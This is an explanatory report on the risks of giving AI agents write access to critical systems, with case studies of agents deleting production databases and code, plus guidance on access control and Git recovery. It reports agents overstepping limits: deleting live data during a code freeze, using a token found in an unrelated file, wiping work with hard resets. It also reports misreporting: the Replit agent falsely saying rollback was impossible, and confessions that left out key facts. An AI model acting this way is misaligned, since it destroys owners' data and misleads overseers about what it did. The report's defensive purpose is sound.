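# Organisational risks from AI agents with write access to critical systems

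## What it means to give an agent write access

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and carries out steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that accepts typed commands), a database client or a cloud service. It runs commands that a chatbot would only draft for a person to run. If its tools can create, change or delete data, code, settings or infrastructure, the agent has write access, and a wrong step alters a real system.

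Companies use such agents for routine work like fixing bugs, updating servers and correcting customer records. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released guidance on the practice with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies note that agents increasingly work inside "mission-critical environments". According to TechInformed, they warn organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise starting with low-risk tasks.

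### From a request to a changed system

Suppose an engineer at an online shop types "fix the failing deployment" to an agent. (Deploying software means putting a new version of it on the servers that run it.) The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model that sentence with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to run a command, such as one that fetches the last hundred lines of the server's log. Nothing outside the model has changed yet, because a language model on its own only produces text.

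The harness then runs the command, either at once or after asking the engineer. The command reaches the cloud service that hosts the shop, along with a credential (a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof that the holder may act). The service checks whether the credential covers the operation, and this check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the command. If the credential covers the operation, the service carries it out and returns some output, which the harness adds to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and the process repeats until the model writes a closing message or someone stops it.

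The agent's early steps mostly involve reading information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) works through nearly the same task, in which the agent compares the running version with the expected one, inspects the logs and queries the servers' health. None of these steps changes anything. If the log shows that the new version crashes because the database lacks a column, the model might propose going back to the previous version, adding the column, or deleting the database and rebuilding it from its definition. Any of these could clear the error, and each reaches the harness as a line of text to pass on, but only the last destroys the shop's orders.

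Companies let software change their live systems long before agents existed. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes their trust in that software to determinism, since engineers can review a scheduled job or a deployment script once and then rely on it to do the same thing every time. An agent can act differently on identical input because its model samples its output randomly or because the vendor has updated the model. If an agent repaired last week's deployment correctly, engineers therefore have less reason to expect it to repair this week's correctly than they would with a script.

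### Credentials and the systems behind them

A credential's scope is the set of systems and operations it allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example of wide scope from GitHub, where many companies keep their code. An agent with an older "classic" access token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A finer-grained token can confine the agent to reading a single repository. That would have prevented the attack the paper describes, but the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs write access, and the task after that may need another repository. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes even narrower permissions that let an agent read only certain rows of a dataset, with access to sensitive systems lasting no longer than the task.

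The risk from a given scope of access depends on how the company has arranged its systems. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is the copy on which engineers try changes first. An agent confined to staging can break things without doing much harm. But if its staging token also works on production, the agent stays confined only as long as it names the right target in each command.

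Many companies also describe their infrastructure in files. The files list the servers, databases and network rules that should exist. A tool such as Terraform compares this list with what does exist, then creates, changes or deletes things until the two match. An agent that edits these files can therefore change the infrastructure itself. If it removes the entry for a database and then runs the tool, the tool will try to delete the database.

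Backups let a company restore lost data only if they survive whatever destroyed the original. Jarmak cites a practitioner's self-reported account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, using credentials that also reached the backups. Although an architecture diagram shows a live database and its backup as separate components, the access system in that incident allowed one identity to delete both.

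### How agents come by their access

In what seems to be the most common arrangement, the agent inherits its operator's login. When an engineer starts a coding agent on a laptop, every command it runs goes out under the engineer's account, with whatever cloud and database sessions happen to be open. The company chose that access for the engineer, probably years ago, and relied on the engineer's judgement for the rest; nobody decided what the agent should reach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of practitioners in which 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access (full administrative control of a machine), and 23.4% said they would never grant it permission to delete. But an ordinary login already includes the power to delete the user's files, so anyone who wants to keep an agent from deleting has to block it with a sandbox or a harness setting.

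Alternatively, someone issues the agent a token of its own. This at least forces them to choose a scope, but they must do so before anyone knows what the work will require. The scope is usually broad because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, an agent is valuable for its ability to improvise, which tempts developers to hand over a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. Access also grows during a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, 12% of the stops the agent initiated were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. An engineer who wants the job finished has good reason to paste in whichever key is at hand.

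Agents also gain access through connections to business software such as email, file storage and the customer database. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small program, called an MCP server, presents an outside system to the agent as a set of tools. An agent can have several routes to the same system. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool with the user's login, or through a tool that runs code with an access token. Switching off the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

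Finally, an agent can find passwords and tokens that developers have left in configuration files and scripts. An agent that searches a folder for the cause of an error will read them. Jarmak lists other indirect paths. An agent that cannot delete a backup itself might take on an administrator's role, edit the policy that governs access, or ask a less restricted service to delete it. An inventory of the tools named in the agent's instructions does not include any of these paths.

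Least privilege is the long-standing rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates it for agents, adding that the scope of access should change with the task and that wider access should require explicit authorisation rather than follow from permissions assigned at deployment. Three of the four routes above don't meet this standard by default, and an issued token meets it only if somebody keeps its scope up to date.

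### Instructions and permissions

A company can try to stop an agent from changing a production database in two ways. It can put an instruction in the model's input, such as "never modify the production database", or it can set permissions in the database itself so that the agent's credential can read tables but not alter them.

An instruction works by making some of the model's outputs less likely, and no later step checks whether the model followed it. If the model misreads the instruction, gives more weight to a later one, or mistakes production for staging, it issues the forbidden command and the harness runs it on the database. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts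 this as a case of real data loss.

A permission limits an agent whatever the model produces, because the database checks each command against the credential's rights and refuses any that exceed them. Jarmak writes, "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where blast radius means everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before a fresh authorisation decision. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should hold up as models become more capable, since nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never received. That seems right for the withheld credential, but it does not cover a second credential with the same reach in a file the agent can open.

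The harness sits between the model and the target system, and can refuse a command or hold it until a person approves. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so the model cannot simply overlook it. But a harness that judges commands by their wording has to recognise the dangerous ones, and most destructive effects can be achieved with several different commands. The target system is better placed to block them because every route to the data ends there.

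Permissions have their own shortcomings. Some platforms offer only coarse scopes, so a token that allows harmless requests also allows deletion. Jarmak notes that the practitioner who reported the nine-second deletion had found no satisfactory answer to this except human approval of each call. Permissions can also be too tight. In one organisation's account of a year of internal agents, again self-reported, agents made decisions from partial information because their access was too limited. This supports broad read access, but not broad write access. Permissions also can't ensure that an agent deletes the right records. If its job includes deleting old records, its credential must allow deletion, and the model chooses which ones to delete. Instructions still matter for those choices because they reduce the number of bad proposals.

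### What can go wrong, and by which route

There are three kinds of harm. Disruption covers deleted or corrupted data, lost code and outages. Security exposure means that the agent leaves a system open to others. To make a health check pass, for example, it might remove a firewall rule or give a service account more rights. Loss of secrets means that confidential material, such as customer records or trade secrets, reaches unauthorised people. (A trade secret is valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, so careless handling can end its legal status as well as its secrecy.) This last harm does not always require write access to the system that holds the secret. Jarmak points out that anything an identity can read may leak through the model's output, which a read-only credential does not prevent.

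Any of these can result from the agent's own error or from an outsider's influence, most often through prompt injection, in which someone plants text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. In the deployment example, an attacker could plant such text in the log if it records what visitors type into the shop. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, makes the same division between agent failure and external manipulation. It adds malfunctioning tools as a separate source, such as a tool that fails to verify who is asking before it performs a privileged action.

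Public records contain many accidental failures and many attacks. Kumar and colleagues catalogue 487 disclosed events, most of them involving generative AI, and distinguish harm that a real party suffered from weaknesses that someone only demonstrated. Of these events, 92 are safety failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks observed in the wild, and 92 of those did real harm. The remaining 285 are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, five of which did real harm. These counts don't measure how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many ran without incident and many failures never become public. They do show that a company is at risk even if nobody attacks it. An agent that makes a mistake and one that an attacker has hijacked act through the same credential, so both can do only what it allows.

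### How widely organisations grant it

The best available measure of write access comes from Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, who collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or directly modify something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that modify things rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of these tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Access through these general-purpose tools is hard to restrict, because they can reach whatever the browser or computer is logged in to. Download data were available for only about a fifth of the MCP servers in the study. A downloaded tool may also never be used, and Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers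 are trying out.

Surveys of organisations suggest more modest adoption. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, and 10% said the same of software engineering. Write access to critical systems is most likely in these functions, but the figures do not separate agents that can write from agents that only read. The percentages would be higher if they included pilots that have not reached the scaling stage.

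Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures cover only one provider's traffic, and the model classified each call in isolation. That makes the irreversibility figure less reliable, because a deletion is irreversible only if no usable backup exists, and a tool call seldom shows whether one does.

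## Four cases of deleted production systems

The owner of a deleted database may not know for days whether the loss is permanent. In three of the four incidents, an agent deleted a live database and the owner had good reason to think that recent data was permanently lost. Each time, the hosting company turned out to have a usable copy. The fourth incident interrupted a service at Amazon, which denies that AI was the cause.

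The evidence is uneven across the four cases. The three database owners published their own accounts, and in two of those cases the hosting company replied publicly. For the Amazon incident, outsiders have only what four unnamed people told a newspaper and Amazon's written response.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit's agent by "vibe coding" an app for that community, which means he described the software in ordinary language and the agent wrote it. SaaStr says the work took more than 100 hours over nine days. By the ninth day the app's database held records about real executives and companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission.

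The agent worked directly on the live database. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real users' data. SaaStr's team had assumed that test and live data were kept separate, and wonders in its account whether that was its own fault. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr adds that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze.

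The cause of the deletion is less certain. According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and then ran destructive commands. The word seems to come from the agent's own later explanation, and SaaStr gives no log of the commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself in a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible".

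The database had contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin looked for a way to recover them, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He believed it and complained publicly. But The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reversed changes to both the database and the code. Masad also wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. SaaStr later confirmed that the recovery worked, and remarked that the agent's false answer had nearly prevented it. The agent had answered without access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had no information about the feature.

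According to SaaStr, Masad announced fixes within 72 hours. The main one gave each app separate development and production databases and confined the agent to the development one by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that this change was in beta testing that month. Replit also gave the agent access to the missing documentation and promised a planning mode in which users could talk to it without risk of changes. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

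This separation is incomplete. According to Replit's current documentation, publishing an app applies any structural changes in the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. If an agent drops a column during development and the user publishes without noticing, the deletion can reach live data. Rollback now leaves databases alone by default, and Replit's guide to checkpoints directs users who want to recover production data to a separate point-in-time restore, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment. A user who remembers the one-click restore of 2025 could easily assume that today's rollback button also restores the database by default.

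### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. He knew the tool involved well enough to teach it, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him. His own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how he set out on the evening of 26 February 2026 to use the coding agent Claude Code to move another project's website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

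Claude Code could run both Terraform and AWS's own command-line tool, with credentials that covered the course platform. Grigorev's timeline also mentions automatic approval, which skips Terraform's usual wait for someone to type "yes" after it lists the planned changes.

What happened next depended on Terraform's state file. Terraform's configuration files list what should exist, while the state file records what Terraform has already created, including each item's identifier at the cloud provider. Terraform uses this record to match an entry in the configuration to a real database. When someone requests a plan, Terraform compares the configuration with the state file and checks whether the recorded items still exist, but it does not search the cloud account for anything else. If the state file is missing, Terraform proposes to build everything from scratch. If the file is out of date, the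 plan does not account for anything created since. The command `terraform destroy` deletes the items listed in the state file, even if the person running it meant to delete something else.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform began to build a second copy of his infrastructure. He noticed the long list of new resources and asked the agent about it. The agent correctly replied that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates alongside the production systems. He then told the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those, using the AWS tool.

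While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. Soon afterwards the agent wrote that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That reasoning would have been correct with the state file the agent had just overwritten. The old file described production accurately but predated the duplicates, so the command deleted what Grigorev wanted to keep.

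The deletion came only after the missing state file had arrived, when the agent swapped one state file for another and nobody looked at what the new one listed. That step was more dangerous than the "small setup mistake on a new laptop" to which Fortune (2026) traces the loss. The setup mistake explains the duplicates, but an engineer who took the lesson to be "never lose the state file" would miss the danger of the unchecked swap.

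The command removed the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automated snapshots also disappeared, because the request to AWS included their deletion. Grigorev could see a log entry for the previous night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it.

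Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff confirmed that the database and snapshots were gone from his account, then found one snapshot on their side that his console did not show. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev does not explain why AWS still had that snapshot, so other customers have little reason to count on one.

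Grigorev describes no change at AWS. He made the repairs himself:

- He moved the state file to shared online storage, so that every computer works from the same one.
- He switched on deletion protection for the database, both in Terraform and in AWS.
- He created backups that Terraform does not manage, in storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
- He set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works.
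- He stopped letting the agent execute Terraform commands. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

He notes that someone can still turn deletion protection off from the command line. An agent with the same credentials could presumably turn it off too, though that would be an extra and more conspicuous step.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote the first account of the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before the incident was resolved. Crane writes that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment. This appears to be the nine-second deletion that Jarmak cites.

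Reports differ on the date, but Crane's account places the deletion on Friday 24 April 2026, as does the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. Crane writes that it happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, one day after an announcement he dates to 23 April. He was writing on Saturday 25 April, which probably explains the later date in some reports.

During the task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (the disk on which a hosted database keeps its files) at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. When critics suggested that Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reports. Both descriptions fit the facts, since nobody had handed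 the token to the agent, but the agent could open the file that contained it and Railway accepted it.

The agent used that token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which belonged to production. Railway's API carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether access through Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that the tokens have no scopes, so each one is "effectively root". *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, lists separate tokens for an account, a workspace and a project. Customers can further limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave the widest access.

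Railway's specific list is more convincing than Crane's general statement about whether narrower tokens existed. But the listed tokens differ in where they work. Apart from a separate login system for third-party apps, Abdelwahab mentions nothing that would let a token manage domains but not delete volumes, so Crane's complaint that he could not restrict a token by operation still seems correct. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected production, but a token for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's data.

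The accounts also differ on backups. According to Railway documentation quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and his newest recoverable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

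According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not the customer sets any up, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The outcome supports him, at least for this volume. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Still, Crane could not see or restore those copies himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. An offsite copy that takes three days to appear prevents permanent loss, but a rental firm still has to serve customers over a weekend without its data.

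Railway changed its API so that deletions now take effect after 48 hours and the owner can undo them in the meantime. Its dashboard already worked this way before the incident. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. The delay requires no confirmation, so it only helps if the owner notices the deletion in time. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so it would have been enough in his case.

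### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The AWS incident became public two months after it happened. On 20 February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that AWS engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes to a customer-facing system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the four sources were unnamed and that AWS never released its internal report on the cause. The public record does not show what the engineers had asked Kiro to do.

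In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

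Neither side mentions lost customer data, so the known harm is the outage. They also don't explain how the service was restored. Presumably someone finished rebuilding the environment, but Amazon has not confirmed that. Afterwards Amazon introduced what it calls numerous safeguards, but it names only one, mandatory peer review for production access.

The Financial Times's sources and Amazon disagree less about the deletion than their tone suggests. The sources describe what Kiro did, and Amazon explains why the system permitted it. Both accounts can be true, because the deletion required both the command and the permission. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, which is an odd way to describe 13 hours but does not directly contradict that figure.

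The accounts conflict over a second incident. The Financial Times reported two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes the company as denying an effect on any "customer facing AWS service". That narrower wording does not rule out an internal incident.

According to The Decoder, Amazon also told Reuters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. This is the weakest part of its case. The role's excessive permissions show that a person could have deleted the environment, but not that a person repairing a live service would have been as likely to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison. Amazon makes Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in the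 answer, and the unnamed sources may also have had motives. The internal report might settle the matter.

Amazon's diagnosis is still useful to other companies because an administrator can correct a role today. But "user error" is a poor label if it leads a company to ignore the agent's behaviour, since the damage from an excessive permission depends on how often a person or an agent uses it badly.

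### The lost season of The Challenge Sverige

A loss at a Swedish television company in October 2026 raises the same question of blame, with even less evidence. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show The Challenge Sverige. The agent reportedly erased the edited episodes, and with them several hundred days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

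TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said that the main problem was a failed backup at the production company, Mastiff. By the afternoon, TV4 was attributing the loss to a "human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI", according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interprets Lindqvist's remarks as not ruling AI out. The phrase "human factor" would also cover a person carelessly giving an agent access, so it does not by itself establish what deleted the files.

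This incident therefore cannot count as a confirmed deletion by an agent, but TV4 itself attributes the loss to a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but TV4 has to re-edit the whole season, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. A working backup of the edited episodes would have saved the season regardless of who or what deleted them.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

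After two of the deletions, the agent wrote what looked like a confession. The Replit agent called its action a catastrophic failure and said it had violated explicit instructions. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presented the list as "the agent on the record, in writing". Many reports repeated such statements as explanations of the cause, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* told readers to be skeptical of details reported by the chatbot.

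When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a plausible reply to the conversation so far, which normally includes its rules, the commands it ran and their results. The reply does not have to match the computation that produced the earlier command. If the conversation contains a rule against destructive actions, a deletion and an angry user, the model is likely to apologise and cite the rule, whatever caused the deletion.

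The wording of both confessions shows this influence. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, and the agent's answer repeated the accusation point by point. The PocketOS agent's answer opens with what appears to be a quoted rule, in capital letters, against guessing. The agent then describes its own conduct as guessing, which may be accurate but repeats the word used in the rule.

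Confessions can also be wrong or leave out the most important fact. The Replit agent that admitted fault also claimed that rollback was impossible, which anyone could disprove by trying the feature. The PocketOS agent's confession, as Crane quotes it, doesn't mention that the agent took a token from an unrelated file. An investigator who relied on the confession would miss this step, without which the deletion request would have failed.

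A confession can still suggest what to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. This fits the known facts, since the task was in staging and the volume served production. An engineer could test this explanation by looking for signs of the assumption in what the agent wrote before the deletion, or by rerunning the task many times in a harmless copy with the volume clearly labelled as production. If the agent still deleted the volume, a mistaken assumption about staging would be a poor explanation.

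Text that an agent writes before it acts deserves more weight, because the model uses it as part of the input when generating the command. Grigorev's agent said it would run `terraform destroy` and gave a reason while there was still time to stop it. But it did not mention the replaced state file, and Grigorev found its reason logical. The record of commands and file changes would have been a better guide than the agent's explanation.

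Taking a confession at face value can also lead to the wrong repair. The confession describes the event as disobedience, so the owner may respond by writing a stricter rule, even though both agents already had strict rules. Crane published the confession prominently but called instead for enforcement in the token system and in the code that handles deletions.

### Which barrier would have stopped each loss

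In each case, one barrier would have prevented the loss or made it quickly reversible, even if the model had produced the same command. The choice of barrier is most certain for Replit. If the agent's commands could not have reached the live records, the agent could not have deleted them, however it reacted to empty query results.

PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, which did not prevent the deletion because the token also worked in production. A token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but PocketOS needed this one to manage domains, and a token suited to that job might have had to reach production anyway. Delayed deletion is safer because it works regardless of which token is used.

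Grigorev could have caught the mistake by reading the list of resources that Terraform was about to destroy, but it was late in the evening and he already believed that the list contained only duplicates. Deletion protection would have made AWS refuse to delete the database whether or not he read the list. It might not have saved the network and servers, but he rebuilt those fairly quickly from his Terraform files.

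The AWS entry is the least certain, because nobody outside Amazon knows what the engineers' task required. If it required permission to delete the environment, a narrower role would have blocked legitimate work, and a second person's review would have been the better barrier.

| Case | What the agent did | Barrier | Available at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Ran destructive commands on the app's only database | A separate production database that the agent cannot change | No. Replit introduced it afterwards |
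| DataTalks.Club | Ran `terraform destroy` with a state file that listed production | Deletion protection on the database | Yes. Grigorev switched it on afterwards |
| PocketOS | Deleted a production volume with an account-wide token | A 48-hour delay before deletion takes effect | Only in Railway's dashboard, not in the API |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Deleted an environment to recreate it, according to the Financial Times's sources | A role that does not permit deleting that environment | Probably. Amazon says that the role was misconfigured |

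## How code is destroyed and what version control saves

SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered their databases from copies that their hosting companies turned out to have. Software developers are usually better prepared because they keep their code in a version control system, which records successive states of a project so that they can return to earlier ones. Most use Git. Agents still destroy code in projects that use it, because Git can only restore what somebody has recorded, and it normally keeps that record in the same folder as the code.

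### What Git records

A developer edits files in a project folder, known as the working files. Git stores a snapshot of these edits only when the developer makes a commit, as GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) explains. Before committing, the developer uses `git add` to choose which changes to include, a step called staging. Each commit points to the one before it, and a branch is a label on the latest commit in a chain. Teams usually keep the accepted version of their code on a branch called `main` and try out changes on other branches.

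The project and its history together form a repository. Git keeps the history in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project folder. Most teams also have a shared remote copy on a host such as GitHub. Scrimba's *Undoing changes and commits in Git* describes pushing as sending a developer's commits to that copy, and pulling as bringing teammates' commits down. Uncommitted edits stay on the developer's computer.

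Git seldom erases a commit immediately. If a branch stops pointing to a commit, the data stays in `.git`, and a local log called the reflog records where the branch pointed before. A developer can find the commit there and attach a new branch to it. This is why Git's *Undoing Things* says that committed work can almost always be recovered, even from a deleted branch, but that lost work that was never committed is "likely never to be seen again".

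These recovery routes expire. According to Git's documentation, reflog entries last 90 days by default, but normally only 30 if their commits are no longer on the branch, which is the limit that matters after a loss. Once no branch or reflog entry leads to a piece of data, routine clean-up deletes it if it is more than two weeks old. Staged files that were never committed have no reflog entry, so only the two-week limit protects them. That probably explains why GFZ Potsdam (2021), in a course for researchers, says anything committed or at least staged can be recovered for about two weeks.

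The reflog exists only in the copy of the repository where the commands ran, and pushing does not copy it to the remote. If an agent works on a temporary cloud machine, the reflog is lost when the machine is deleted.

### What each destructive operation removes

| Operation | What disappears | Where to recover it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the project folder | Working files and the local history | The remote copy, up to the last push, or a backup | As long as that copy exists |
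| Discarding uncommitted changes | Edits since the last commit | Git, for staged content only | About two weeks |
| Removing untracked files | Files that nobody has added to Git | A backup or the editor's own history | Depends on those tools |
| Rewriting local history | Commits from the branch | The reflog | 30 days by default, or less if a clean-up runs early |
| Force-pushing rewritten history | Commits from the shared branch | A teammate's copy, or the reflog where the rewrite ran | Until those copies discard the old commits |
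| Deleting an unmerged branch | The label that leads to its commits | The reflog or another copy | 30 days in the reflog |
| Deleting the hosted repository | The shared copy | A developer's full copy, or the host | The host sets its own limit |

A small mistake in a command that deletes a directory can remove far more than intended. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes an agent that meant to remove three project folders but added `~/`, the user's entire home directory. The command deleted years of project files along with family photos. Recovery software can sometimes restore deleted files, but Docker notes that these were on a solid-state drive with TRIM, which tells the drive which blocks it may erase and so makes recovery less likely. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on Google's developer forum, reports a smaller case in which an agent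 deleted a whole web application while removing one conflicting folder. The explanation of the cause comes from the agent's own account, so it is less certain than the loss itself.

Agents can also discard edits without deleting any folder. The command `git reset --hard` moves a branch to a chosen commit and makes the working files match it. The `--mixed` option instead leaves the changes from the removed commits in the working files, according to Smashing Magazine's *A Guide To Undoing Mistakes With Git (Part 1)* (2021). After a hard reset, the reflog can bring back commits but not edits that were never committed. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) says that three unrelated users reported losing uncommitted work to hard resets or similar Git commands between 25 April and 8 May 2026. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity also reported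 losing 1,900 uncommitted lines. Such reports need checking, since one developer who blamed Claude Code for repeated hard resets later traced them to a tool he had built himself.

An untracked file is one that Git isn't set to follow. A hard reset normally leaves untracked files alone, but `git clean` deletes them, and Git has no copy of any that were never committed. Files can also become untracked by accident. In *claude code ate my repo*, a developer describes a commit that dropped 876 files, totalling 181,122 lines, from Git's list of tracked files. The files and their history survived, but running `git clean` at that moment would have deleted the current files from the disk, including any edits made since they were last committed.

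Rewriting history replaces existing commits with altered ones. Developers do this for good reasons, such as removing a password from every past version. The developer in *How I recovered code that Claude lost* had told the agent to erase a file from the history. The agent first made a backup branch, then ran a rewriting tool with `--force` to get past the tool's safety check. The tool rewrote every branch, including the backup. Git usually keeps the old commits for 30 days, but the tool immediately ran Git's clean-up, which deleted them. Nobody had pushed the code to GitHub, so the developer had to recover it by other means.

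A host normally rejects a push of rewritten history because the shared branch contains commits that the new version lacks. A force-push overrides the rejection and replaces the shared branch. Teammates who have not yet updated their copies still have the old commits, so the first step is to ask them not to pull. Their copies can also restore a deleted repository's code, but not necessarily the discussions and settings stored on the host. GitHub has long let owners restore most deleted repositories within 90 days, but a company should check its own host's rules before it needs them.

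### A day of uncommitted work

Suppose a developer at the online shop last committed at six yesterday evening. Today she has edited twelve existing files and created three new ones for a checkout page. At noon she staged one of the edited files, then kept working on it. At five she asks an agent to bring in a colleague's changes. Git stops with an error because the pull would overwrite her edits. The agent runs `git reset --hard`, and the pull then succeeds.

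Everything up to yesterday evening is safe. Eleven of the twelve edited files are back at yesterday's version, and Git has no record of what she wrote in them today. Git still has the noon version of the staged file, without its filename or the afternoon's edits, and she can find it by searching for unattached data. The three new files are still in the folder. But if one of them has the same name as one of the colleague's files, the next pull may fail, and an agent that clears the error with `git clean` will delete all three.

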